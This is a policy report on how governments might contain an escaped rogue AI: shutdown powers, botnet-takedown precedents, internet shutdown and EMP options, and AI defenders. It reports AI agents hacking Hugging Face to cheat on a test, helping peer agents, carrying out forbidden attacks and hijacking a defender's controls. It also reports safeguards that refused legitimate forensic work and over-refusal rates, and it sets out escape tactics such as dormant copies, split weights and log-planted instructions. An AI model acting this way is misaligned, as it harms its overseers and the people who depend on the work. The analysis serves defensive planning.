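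| Write escalation procedures and rehearse them | OpenAI adopted faster alerts and automatic pauses after July; regular drills remain largely voluntary |
| Coordinate between countries | Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel but published no threshold for using it |
| Prepare fast, flexible containment and research better methods | Congress has not passed the Kill Switch Act |
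| Protect weights and show with evidence that models are safe | The EU's code asks for both; METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for ruling out misalignment |

Governments have done the least about what happens after a report arrives. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found that there was no clear threshold for an emergency response, and none of the countries described here has published one. The triggers in the Kill Switch Act come closest. Until a government adopts a threshold, the official who receives a warning will have to decide whether it is an emergency and then look for a law that authorizes a response.

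### Should anyone have such a power?

Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends that such powers expire automatically and that independent boards be able to revoke them. The Kill Switch Act has protections such as a report to Congress and court review, but its orders have no expiry date. The Act also covers more than rogue AI. An order could require a company to suspend a user whom the Secretary considered a risk for breaking the company's terms of service. A government could misuse this power against a journalist or a political opponent.

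A president with the power to shut down AI could threaten a company with far more than the loss of defence contracts. The Pentagon has already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The resulting litigation was still pending in June, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center*. The sponsors could reduce the danger of abuse by limiting shutdown orders to AI acting on its own and requiring a new decision every few days. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* likewise recommends separating misuse by people from AI that escapes control.

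Officials could also order a shutdown in good faith and be wrong. The June export controls cut off every Fable 5 user over a flaw in the model's safeguards, and the government reversed itself within weeks. A mistaken shutdown will do more damage as more hospitals, banks and utilities depend on AI. Supporters of the bill answer that its graduated steps let officials start with one account or capability, and that being able to stop AI makes it safer to move quickly with it. That is persuasive for mild measures, but an AI trying to escape could use the time that caution gave it. Companies would therefore need working backups before officials could safely order a full shutdown early.

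People can support a shutdown power without believing the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world. The incidents of 2026 showed that agents can attack other companies without their developer noticing. Some opponents think the danger is exaggerated, and Trump called the takeover claim a "hoax" in September.

A shutdown mechanism would also be a target. American telephone companies maintain systems for court-ordered wiretaps, and Chinese hackers who broke into several of those companies in 2024 copied information about the taps. An attacker who controlled an AI company's off switch could disable the systems being used to hunt a rogue AI. The Kill Switch Act would limit this danger by leaving the controls with each company, so there would be no central switch to take over. An attacker might still forge an order, and the bill would require companies to obey "as soon as practicable".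 They would need a way to confirm within minutes that an order was genuine, even if the attacker was already reading their email.

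## What tools could remove an AI that had spread?

Even with a genuine shutdown order, the authorities would need a tool that worked. Engineers can stop a program on a known machine with little harm to anyone else. If the authorities don't know which machines the AI is using, they have to disable more equipment to be sure they include the right ones. The most destructive options, such as shutting down the internet, are for when they have almost lost track of the AI's copies.

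Whether a shutdown works also depends on how the copies are connected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that stopping one instance of an AI stops the wider activity only if the other parts depend on that instance or someone can interrupt them too. An AI that runs in many places may still be controllable, but whoever plans the shutdown has to consider everything that could keep running afterwards.

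### Switching it off at the developer

The developer's engineers would block the model's machines from the internet, stop the programs running it, and cancel the passwords and keys its agents had used. Blocking connections first would keep an agent from copying anything out during the shutdown. The engineers should also save logs and the contents of memory before wiping a machine, because these may show whether the weights were copied elsewhere.

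A shutdown requires a complete list of machines and model versions. Even OpenAI, which had a list of its own models, found one more version to shut down days after its main shutdown in July. A shutdown would also interrupt the developer's research and perhaps its customers' work, though the developer might be able to move customers to an older model.

This is no longer enough once copies are spreading elsewhere. Then, Air and colleagues write, "there is no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that an organisation may believe it has retired agents that are still running as a "shadow population", and that on open networks nobody has the authority to shut them all down.

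### Cutting off machines and money

The next option is to shut down the hardware that the outside copies run on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives an initial list of emergency measures, beginning with finding that hardware. An internet address might lead investigators to a cloud company, which could close the account. If the AI has reached only a few data centres, they would be easy to locate and shut off, but if it runs on home computers or hacked machines around the world, tracking it down could be "effectively impossible".

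They also suggest stricter identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, and publicity campaigns to ask people not to cooperate with the AI. Unlike the other measures, blocking payments doesn't require anyone to find the servers first. At the rental prices in Air and colleagues' experiment, running 100 copies on two GPUs each would cost $12,000 to $19,200 a day. If banks froze the accounts that paid those bills, the cloud companies would soon shut down the servers. But an AI that had stolen its computing power would have no bills, and an AI could also hold some kinds of cryptocurrency that no company can freeze.

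A government could go further and keep track of the chips. Barnett and colleagues graded such measures by whether the technology is ready:

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Shutting off or limiting chips at a data centre | High |
| Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres | Medium |
| Chips that securely report their own location | Low |
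| Monitoring what chips are doing through software or the chips themselves | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting home computers and gaming GPUs | Low |

These grades are preliminary and don't measure whether countries would agree to the measures. A government could send inspectors to a large data centre today, but it couldn't yet query the world's chips for their locations. It would also have to start tracking shipments well before an emergency, since chips that have already been sold are harder to trace.

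These measures would mostly hurt legitimate customers who couldn't quickly prove who they were. They would help most after the first outside copy was made and before the AI owned hardware, had stolen enough of it, or had people willing to run the AI.

### What survived the worm and botnet takedowns

Police and companies have experience removing hostile software from many machines at once. Their usual target is a botnet, a network of hacked computers that criminals or spies control remotely.

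The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier. Each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 web addresses a day and tried to contact them for new instructions. Conficker's author could send instructions by registering any one of these addresses, so the defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, the organisations that manage internet names, antivirus companies and academics formed a working group to do this without an official sponsor. After the group made a few errors, the author updated nearly a million machines to a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 2009. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, and it largely succeeded.

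The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, drew on interviews with 15 members of the group. They saw keeping the author from controlling the botnet as their biggest success and failing to clean the infected computers as their biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million computers still had the Conficker worm six years later. The national centres that Germany, Japan and several other countries had set up to help people clean their machines had no visible effect on Conficker. The clean-up seemed to be slower than the replacement of computers running Windows XP.

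In the terms used for rogue AI, the working group contained Conficker but never neutralised it. That was tolerable because the machines still infected were waiting for instructions that never came, whereas a working copy of a rogue AI wouldn't need instructions.

Police went further with Emotet, a program that spread through email and installed other criminals' software. It relied on several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, authorities in nine countries took part in or assisted an operation against it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers. Police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their countries with their own file, which the infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the computers off from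 the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed.

On 25 April a further police command uninstalled Emotet from the remaining computers, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that the gang came back in November with help from another botnet, TrickBot, which installed a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. Police had removed the program from the victims' machines, but the gang still had it. An AI could return in the same way if one person kept a copy of its weights.

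In December 2023 the FBI also got a court's permission to remove malware from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices, which the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was using to hide where its attacks came from. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* explains that the government first tested the method extensively on the same types of router. The operation deleted the malware and blocked the routers' contact with the botnet, but an owner could undo the blocking by restarting the router. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates, so hackers could break in again.

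Such operations are now fairly routine. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, according to Tsvetkova (2026), in *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*. In April the Justice Department announced another court-authorised operation, this one targeting routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. MeriTalk reported that the routers belonged to people in more than 23 states.

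This method would work best against an AI whose copies depended on a few machines, as Guan and colleagues' experimental worm did. But if every copy ran its own model, seizing a server that the copies used for messages would make it harder for them to work together but wouldn't stop any of them. Police might also have no update channel through which to send a file.

Speed is another difference. The FBI's Emotet investigation began with a North Carolina school district whose network was infected in 2017, more than three years before the takedown. To shrink the number of copies of an AI that kept multiplying, investigators would have to remove more than half of them in each doubling period. They would also have to raid many places at once, because the surviving copies could learn from the first raid. Takedowns are therefore best suited to an AI that has tens or hundreds of copies, when investigators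 know where most of them are.

### Programs that would hunt the AI

If an AI had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe, governments might consider more drastic measures. Vermeer's RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examined three: specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown and nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer chose them because the United States could conceivably use them alone, at short notice and with global effect. He said in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and he wanted to know whether they could work.

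Vermeer's study is exploratory and includes no experiments. It also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, although he expects these to be important in any overall strategy. His conclusions therefore apply to an AI that has already spread, and give little reason to think one can't be caught early.

The AI tools would do the least damage of the three. One kind, "digital vermin", was proposed by Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's at RAND. It would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The vermin would need to break into machines and change themselves quickly enough to survive the AI's attempts to delete them. Ideally they would also have an off switch for use after the crisis, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without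 one, the vermin could keep slowing down people's computers after the rogue AI was gone.

The other kind, a "hunter/killer AI", would enter infected machines and delete the rogue AI. It would need similar hacking skills, the ability to beat an opponent that adapts, and a way for people to keep control of it. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, since an AI under tight restrictions might lose to one without any. But the hunter could use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from hacked devices. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

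He judges AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher, one of the study's peer reviewers, would use them mainly to find and delete what was left after other measures had contained the AI. He thinks a direct shutdown can cut off its power, chips or connections faster than the tools can. Used after containment, the tools would face a weaker opponent, but would also need some way to reach machines that the authorities had disconnected.

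### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself to new places and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet.

The internet consists of roughly 200,000 separate networks, which exchange announcements of the addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would have to control most of those companies at the same time, and many are abroad. Monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start to reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks.

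Another target is the naming system, which turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, using nearly 2,000 machines worldwide. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer considers this the more manageable option. Many computers keep copies of recent answers, so most lookups would probably fail only after about a day. Losing the system might also disrupt people far more than the AI, which could store the numerical addresses and use them directly.

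The authorities could instead disconnect the equipment. More than 1,000 exchange points connect networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are active or planned. Undersea cables carry over 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important cable groups would probably disrupt a large majority of internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, which he considers physically impossible in the time available. Satellites and companies' private connections would keep some traffic moving.

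Vermeer thinks attacks on internet routing or the domain name system might be feasible for a while, but that a physical shutdown probably isn't. All three would disrupt banks, emergency services and industrial controls. They wouldn't remove any copies of the AI, and people would have to organise the search for those copies without the internet.

Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still be useful, although the AI would probably keep spreading. Simple arithmetic supports both points. A 119-gigabyte model takes 16 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection. If the shutdown left only a ten-megabit connection, copying would take more than 26 hours. That would slow the spread a great deal, but existing copies could still exchange short messages almost as easily as before.

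### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can cause damaging voltages in wires and circuits below. Vermeer concentrates on the fastest part of the pulse, which is the most dangerous to electronics. This part peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. Beyond a certain point, a bigger bomb does little to increase that peak.

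A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field from an electromagnetic pulse to about a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so a pulse might wreck the power grid but leave many of the AI's chips intact. Nobody could know the real effect without setting off a weapon.

The number of weapons is a further problem. To produce the strongest fields on the ground, a weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. Each explosion would then cover only about 100,000 square kilometres at more than three-quarters of the peak strength, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100. For a global attack, Vermeer works through an example in which a tenth of the world's land needs to be covered:

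(150 million km² × 0.1) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

There would also have to be pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long these would need to be.

Even if the pulses worked, they would have to harm the AI more than they harmed people's ability to fight it. Without power or communications, people would struggle to deal with an AI that came back from a protected backup. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable. If the authorities knew which sites to hit, they could cut off those sites' electricity instead.

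Vermeer suggests combining the three options, with AI tools first, an internet shutdown next and nuclear pulses only as a last resort. The AI tools would have to come before the shutdown because they need a network to travel through as they hunt the rogue AI. But waiting for them to finish would also give the rogue AI more time to copy itself. Vermeer thinks existing tools, even combined, may not work against an AI that has spread globally, so he considers prevention essential. He also concludes that planning with other countries beforehand would open up better options.

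### How far should a government go?

Gruetzemacher offers a way to match the response to the incident. He ranks the five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs, roughly by how much harm shutting each down would do: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and power. In each of his three classes, the measures depend on whether an AI is deliberately resisting control or the incident is an accident, in which no AI is trying to escape.

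| Class | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: affects one data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using defensive AI | Automatic off switches, isolation, steps that need a person's approval |
| 1: seriously restricts infrastructure | Dividing or closing networks, denying computing power, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
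| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Turning off power and factories despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in many countries at once |

The measures against accidents are mostly circuit breakers, which engineers can reset once the trouble stops. An AI that resists and adapts could prepare for a fixed trigger or wait for the reset, so officials would decide for themselves when to move up the classes.

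The class of measures needed depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself. Gruetzemacher calls a weak AI with little access a "nuisance rogue", which Class 0 measures could handle. A highly capable AI that has just escaped and is still traceable is in what he calls the "self-exfiltration window". A swarm of less capable agents on cloud servers and home devices may be harder to remove because the agents are so numerous and widely spread. The worst case is a highly capable AI that is also deeply embedded.

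He expects few cases where shutting two or three data centres would be enough. He argues that an AI that has got beyond one data centre has probably spread widely, so governments may have to go straight from a local response to a national one. This is plausible for an AI that copies itself easily, but less so for one that needs scarce chips. He also acknowledges that Class 1 measures assume the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can control.

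Gruetzemacher suggests deciding when to move up a class by comparing the damage from the incident with the damage the response would do. If shutting down a network would cost $10 billion, for instance, the shutdown would be justified once the incident was causing about that much harm. Like any trigger based on damage, this could come too late against an AI that is quietly copying itself. Officials would need to count expected harm as well as the harm so far, even though expected harm would be much easier to dispute.

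### Showing that no working copy remains

Before the authorities can safely lift containment, someone has to decide that the last working copy has gone.

Infected machines are hard to count even under good conditions. Machines infected with Conficker contacted the defenders' own servers every day, but one machine could appear under many internet addresses. Asghari and colleagues note that counts based on addresses can be wrong by a factor of ten within days. A rogue AI's copies would have no reason to contact anyone. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI might also split its weights among many home devices, so investigators searching any one device wouldn't find a complete model.

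Waiting for signs of activity helps only with active copies. Suppose that after a long search, officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that no copy remains, a 25 per cent chance that one active copy remains, and a 25 per cent chance that one dormant copy remains. Each month, they have a 30 per cent chance of noticing an active copy and no chance of noticing a dormant one. If they see nothing for a year:

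chance that no copy remains = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7¹² + 0.25) ≈ 66 per cent

A year without signs of activity would almost rule out an active copy, but even after a century the officials could be no more than 67 per cent confident that no copy remained, because a dormant copy would show no signs of activity either.

Health officials faced a similar problem with smallpox, which they declared eradicated after searching for more than two years without finding another natural case. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, and some of it could still grow. The declaration was still reasonable, because stored vials don't infect anyone until someone opens them. A dormant AI would be more dangerous than the vials if it had left a program running to restart it.

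One solution is to make any leftover copy unable to run. Gruetzemacher suggests leaving some containment measures in place indefinitely, or replacing the computers and network equipment, which he thinks would give almost complete confidence. He doubts any society would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential.

A cheaper approach would be to reconnect systems in stages. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting them in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. The authorities could then reconnect one region at a time, watching each before reconnecting the next. If a copy of the AI became active again, it would still be cut off from most of the world. The AI might wait until the last region was reconnected before acting, so the checks would have to continue long after normal life had resumed.

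### What a state would need ready

Most of these tools would be useless to a government that began preparing after the escape. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend more war games, more AI expertise in government and sturdier infrastructure. The record of past takedowns and the two frameworks for AI emergencies point to more specific preparations:

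- An up-to-date list of data centres that could run a leading model, with someone to call at any hour and a tested way to disconnect each site.
- Agreements with cloud companies, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges to freeze suspicious accounts within hours, and a quick way for innocent customers to get them back.
- Records from developers that would help investigators recognise each leading model, including its files and typical behaviour.
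- A standing takedown team with contacts abroad. In the Emotet case, the FBI had to alert authorities in more than 50 countries. The Rendon Group recommends two or three paid staff to manage the volunteers, and an official way to alert the government, because Conficker's opponents had relied on personal contacts.
- A plan for cleaning infected machines from the first day. The Conficker group wished it had paid more attention to this from the start.
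- Radios, private networks or other ways for officials in different countries to talk if they have to shut down the internet.
- Physical off switches at power plants that nobody can override through a computer, and robots that stop working unless people regularly renew their permission to operate.
- Food, medicine and backup power for a long shutdown, so that leaders can afford to order one.
- Written conditions for reconnecting, agreed before anyone is under pressure to end the disruption.

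## Would a state's own AI systems help to contain a rogue one?

A government could use AI for much of this work. Supporters argue that a state with leading models could investigate as fast as a rogue AI moved and run far more copies than it could. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI helps defenders find flaws and reconstruct attacks, but mixed evidence on whether it can stop another AI inside a network. The tests took place on networks the defender already controlled, and defending those is easier than searching other people's machines for a hidden copy.

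### Finding flaws and finding intruders

AI has most clearly helped defenders repair software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian companies that had no access. Relative to the others, the companies in the project more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

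That share fell because the companies disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking yet, while the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Fixing the unexploited flaws leaves a rogue AI fewer ways in later, but the study doesn't show that successful attacks became rarer.

Government bodies report similar results. Engineers at Britain's AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of their own research platform. AISI says the engineers found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Paul Chichester of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to discover, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. In the United States, AI systems in a 2025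 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43.

AI has been worse at noticing an intruder who is already inside a network, which matters more for catching a rogue AI. In April the security company Simbian gave 11 models between 75,000 and 135,000 log entries at a time and asked them to find the attack. The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, picked up signs of about half the stages of an attack but flagged only 4 to 5 per cent of the malicious events. It often looked at the right entry without recognising it as part of the attack. No model found everything in any of the 859 test runs.

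Newer models seem to be better at this. In December, Cisco published a test of 28 models, which Antipov (2026) describes in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.6 per cent on investigating incidents, but the best result on finding threats in Windows records was 64.3 per cent. Cisco asked the models specific questions about each incident, whereas Simbian gave them raw data and no hints. An agency looking for a hidden AI would also have to work from raw data without hints, since it wouldn't know whether there was anything to find.

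No model came first at everything in Cisco's test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber was the best at attacking, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at repairing flaws. A government that bought only the strongest hacking model could therefore end up with one that is mediocre at investigation.

### The models that refused to help Hugging Face

In July, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected a break-in by OpenAI's agents by connecting several signals in its security records. Staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

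Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Within hours, the model helped staff reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Running it locally also kept the logs, and the passwords in them, inside the company.

AISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so Hugging Face was probably using a weaker model than the ones that had attacked it. This is encouraging for states that can't get the best models, because reading the record of an attack seems to take less skill than carrying one out. But the attack was nearly over by the time Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, and the agents' main aim had been to cheat on a test. A hostile AI might leave many more decoys, or better ones.

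OpenAI soon added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. Its safeguards have become stricter for everyone else. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such refusals hinder criminals, but they could also deny help to a hospital or police force that hadn't applied for special access before an attack began.

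Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready on your own hardware. For an intelligence agency, this would also keep secret evidence away from a commercial provider. The agency might still hesitate to rely on a Chinese model, and ruling those out would leave it fewer strong open-weight models to choose from.

### Britain's test of December 2026

On 1 December, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional research company. AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in.

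The models had to take control of the part of the network where the company kept its research. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut another short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

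Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- Nobody was defending the network. Automatic protection ran on its machines, but no person or AI responded to signs of an intrusion.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no passwords.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

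The test was harder in other ways, because the simulated company had none of the forgotten servers, careless employees and old software that real companies have. AISI also thinks the models can do more than the test showed, since larger budgets or better supporting software might improve the results.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

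The test is good evidence that attackers have improved quickly. It doesn't show whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because it measured only attack. A defender might have noticed the models within an hour and disconnected them, or might never have noticed them. The models' speed does show how little time a defender would have. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a twentieth of the 14 days that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases typically stayed hidden.

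### Tests with an AI defender

A few experiments in 2026 pitted an AI attacker against an AI defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) first let an AI attack several simulated networks without an AI defender. They then repeated the attacks with a defender that could strengthen the machines' security, watch for intruders and respond to them. Both sides used Claude Opus 4.6.

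| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Against an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test networks of 6 and 30 machines | Reached every target | Reached none when the defender used its best strategy |
| Military network | Took over all 16 machines | Took over none |
| Company network | Took over 11 of 13 machines | Took over 45 per cent fewer, and advanced a third as fast |

The researchers also tried a smaller defending model that can run on an organisation's own computers. On the company network it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had. But it didn't change the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out of the network. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, just as if nobody had been defending them. Fast detection was useless without good decisions afterwards. (Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller model, so they had no obvious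 reason to publicise this failure.)

A follow-up study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the network may matter more than the model defending it. In its 20 contests, the defender had a 30-minute head start. The attacker broke into the company network in all ten attempts, but all ten attempts on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. Changing the defending model made no difference. The military network was harder to attack even with no defender, when an AI had needed about 48 hours to take it over, compared with four hours for the company network.

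In eight of the ten contests on the company network, the attacker also took over the software that the defender used to manage its machines and sent its own commands through it. Nobody had told the attacker to do this. A security service that used one system to control thousands of computers would give a rogue AI the same opportunity.

Smaller contests also ended roughly level. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 matches in which AI defenders repaired 54 per cent of the flaws while attackers got in through 28 per cent. But the defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant once they also had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion.

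All these contests used simulated networks, and the attacker in the 2026 experiments was several months older than the models in AISI's December test. The results give some support to the claim that a state with equally good AI could protect a well-designed network. They are much weaker evidence that the state could contain a rogue AI, which could avoid such networks by renting a server or breaking into a company that hasn't updated its software.

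### What cyber agencies had by late 2026

Britain has published the most detailed plan. GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, has designed a national "cyber shield" of AI agents to protect energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the system should be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. The agency was already building leading AI into its intelligence analysis software, for example to translate languages and find rare items in large amounts of data.

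ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that the shield's AI agents would start by finding weaknesses, then repair them automatically, and later detect and contain break-ins. Each organisation would control the agents on its own systems. The NCSC also wants a way to block harmful websites and networks across the country automatically. Such blocking would be useful against a known rogue AI, but in 2026 the parts most relevant to containment were still only plans.

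There is less public information about what American agencies and militaries have deployed. The FBI has launched an effort called Countershift against AI cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urged Washington to speed up automated defence and set binding deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure. Booz Allen is a defence contractor that could profit from that work, but its call suggests that the country wasn't yet well protected.

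Access to the best models depends largely on the companies that make them. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it has since fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. AISI could test OpenAI's latest models without safeguards because OpenAI agreed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to leading AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that someone else can revoke it. When American export controls led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, any foreign agency that relied on public access would have lost it through no fault of its own.

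Keast-Butler says Britain can use foreign technology safely if it manages its suppliers and data carefully. That may be enough for routine protection. But in an emergency, an agency would also need a fallback that no company or foreign government could switch off, which for most countries would mean an open-weight model.

The capability gap between a rogue AI and a state's own systems could be widest just after an escape. OpenAI had never released the research model behind most of the July agents, so no outside defender had an equally capable model. Shutting down that model and its relatives was sensible, but it would also have removed the strongest models available for hunting a rogue AI. If a better model escaped, a state might have to choose between hunting it with a weaker model and using one from the same family.

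### Could the defender share the rogue AI's flaws?

A defending AI from the same model family as the rogue AI might recognise its habits, but it might also miss the same clues or make the same bad decisions. OpenAI's agents joined the July attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. There is no direct evidence that a defending agent would help an AI it was hunting, but a government would want to test for this before relying on such an agent.

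Shared blind spots weaken a defence even if no AI is disloyal. Suppose that two monitoring systems each miss a share *m* of attacks, and that *r* measures how closely their errors match, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then:

chance that both miss an attack = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two systems each miss 20 per cent of cases and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same case only 4 per cent of the time. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, that figure rises to 12 per cent. If they are copies that make identical errors, it stays at 20 per cent. This limits the argument that a state could win by running more copies. A thousand copies could read a thousand times as many logs in a day, but they could all overlook the same thing.

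Using models from different companies would help, and Cisco's results are another reason to do so. But it wouldn't remove the problem, because models from more than one company have already misbehaved in similar ways. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking tests. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI also investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during the institute's own testing. A state would want models like these for defence because they are good at finding ways into computers.

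A rogue AI could also manipulate an honest defending AI by planting instructions in the logs it reads. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that AI defences are vulnerable to such attacks. It also describes how anyone with a language model can produce convincing but false reports of software flaws in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check one. A rogue AI could send thousands of these reports to keep its pursuers busy.

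The worst case is a rogue AI that the state had deployed. A national defence system would already have the passwords, computing power and network access that an escaped AI has to acquire, and it might write the logs that investigators relied on. Officials would also be slow to suspect it, because they would expect a system that hunts intruders to cause strange activity on the network. Britain's plan to leave each organisation in control of its own agents would limit the damage, provided that a single stolen key didn't give access to all of them.

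### How much freedom would a defending AI need?

These risks depend on the AI's job. An AI that only reads copies of logs can mislead people, but it can't damage anything directly. One that repairs software could break it or add a hidden weakness. One that disconnects machines could shut down a hospital's systems by mistake. A "hunter/killer" program of the kind Vermeer considered would have the most freedom, since it would have to act inside other people's computers.

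Defenders have so far left the important decisions to people. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which software monitors for threats and carries out scripted responses while people diagnose the problem. Attackers have delegated more. In a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six points. A defender who waits an hour for approval at each step may never catch up with an attacker who doesn't.

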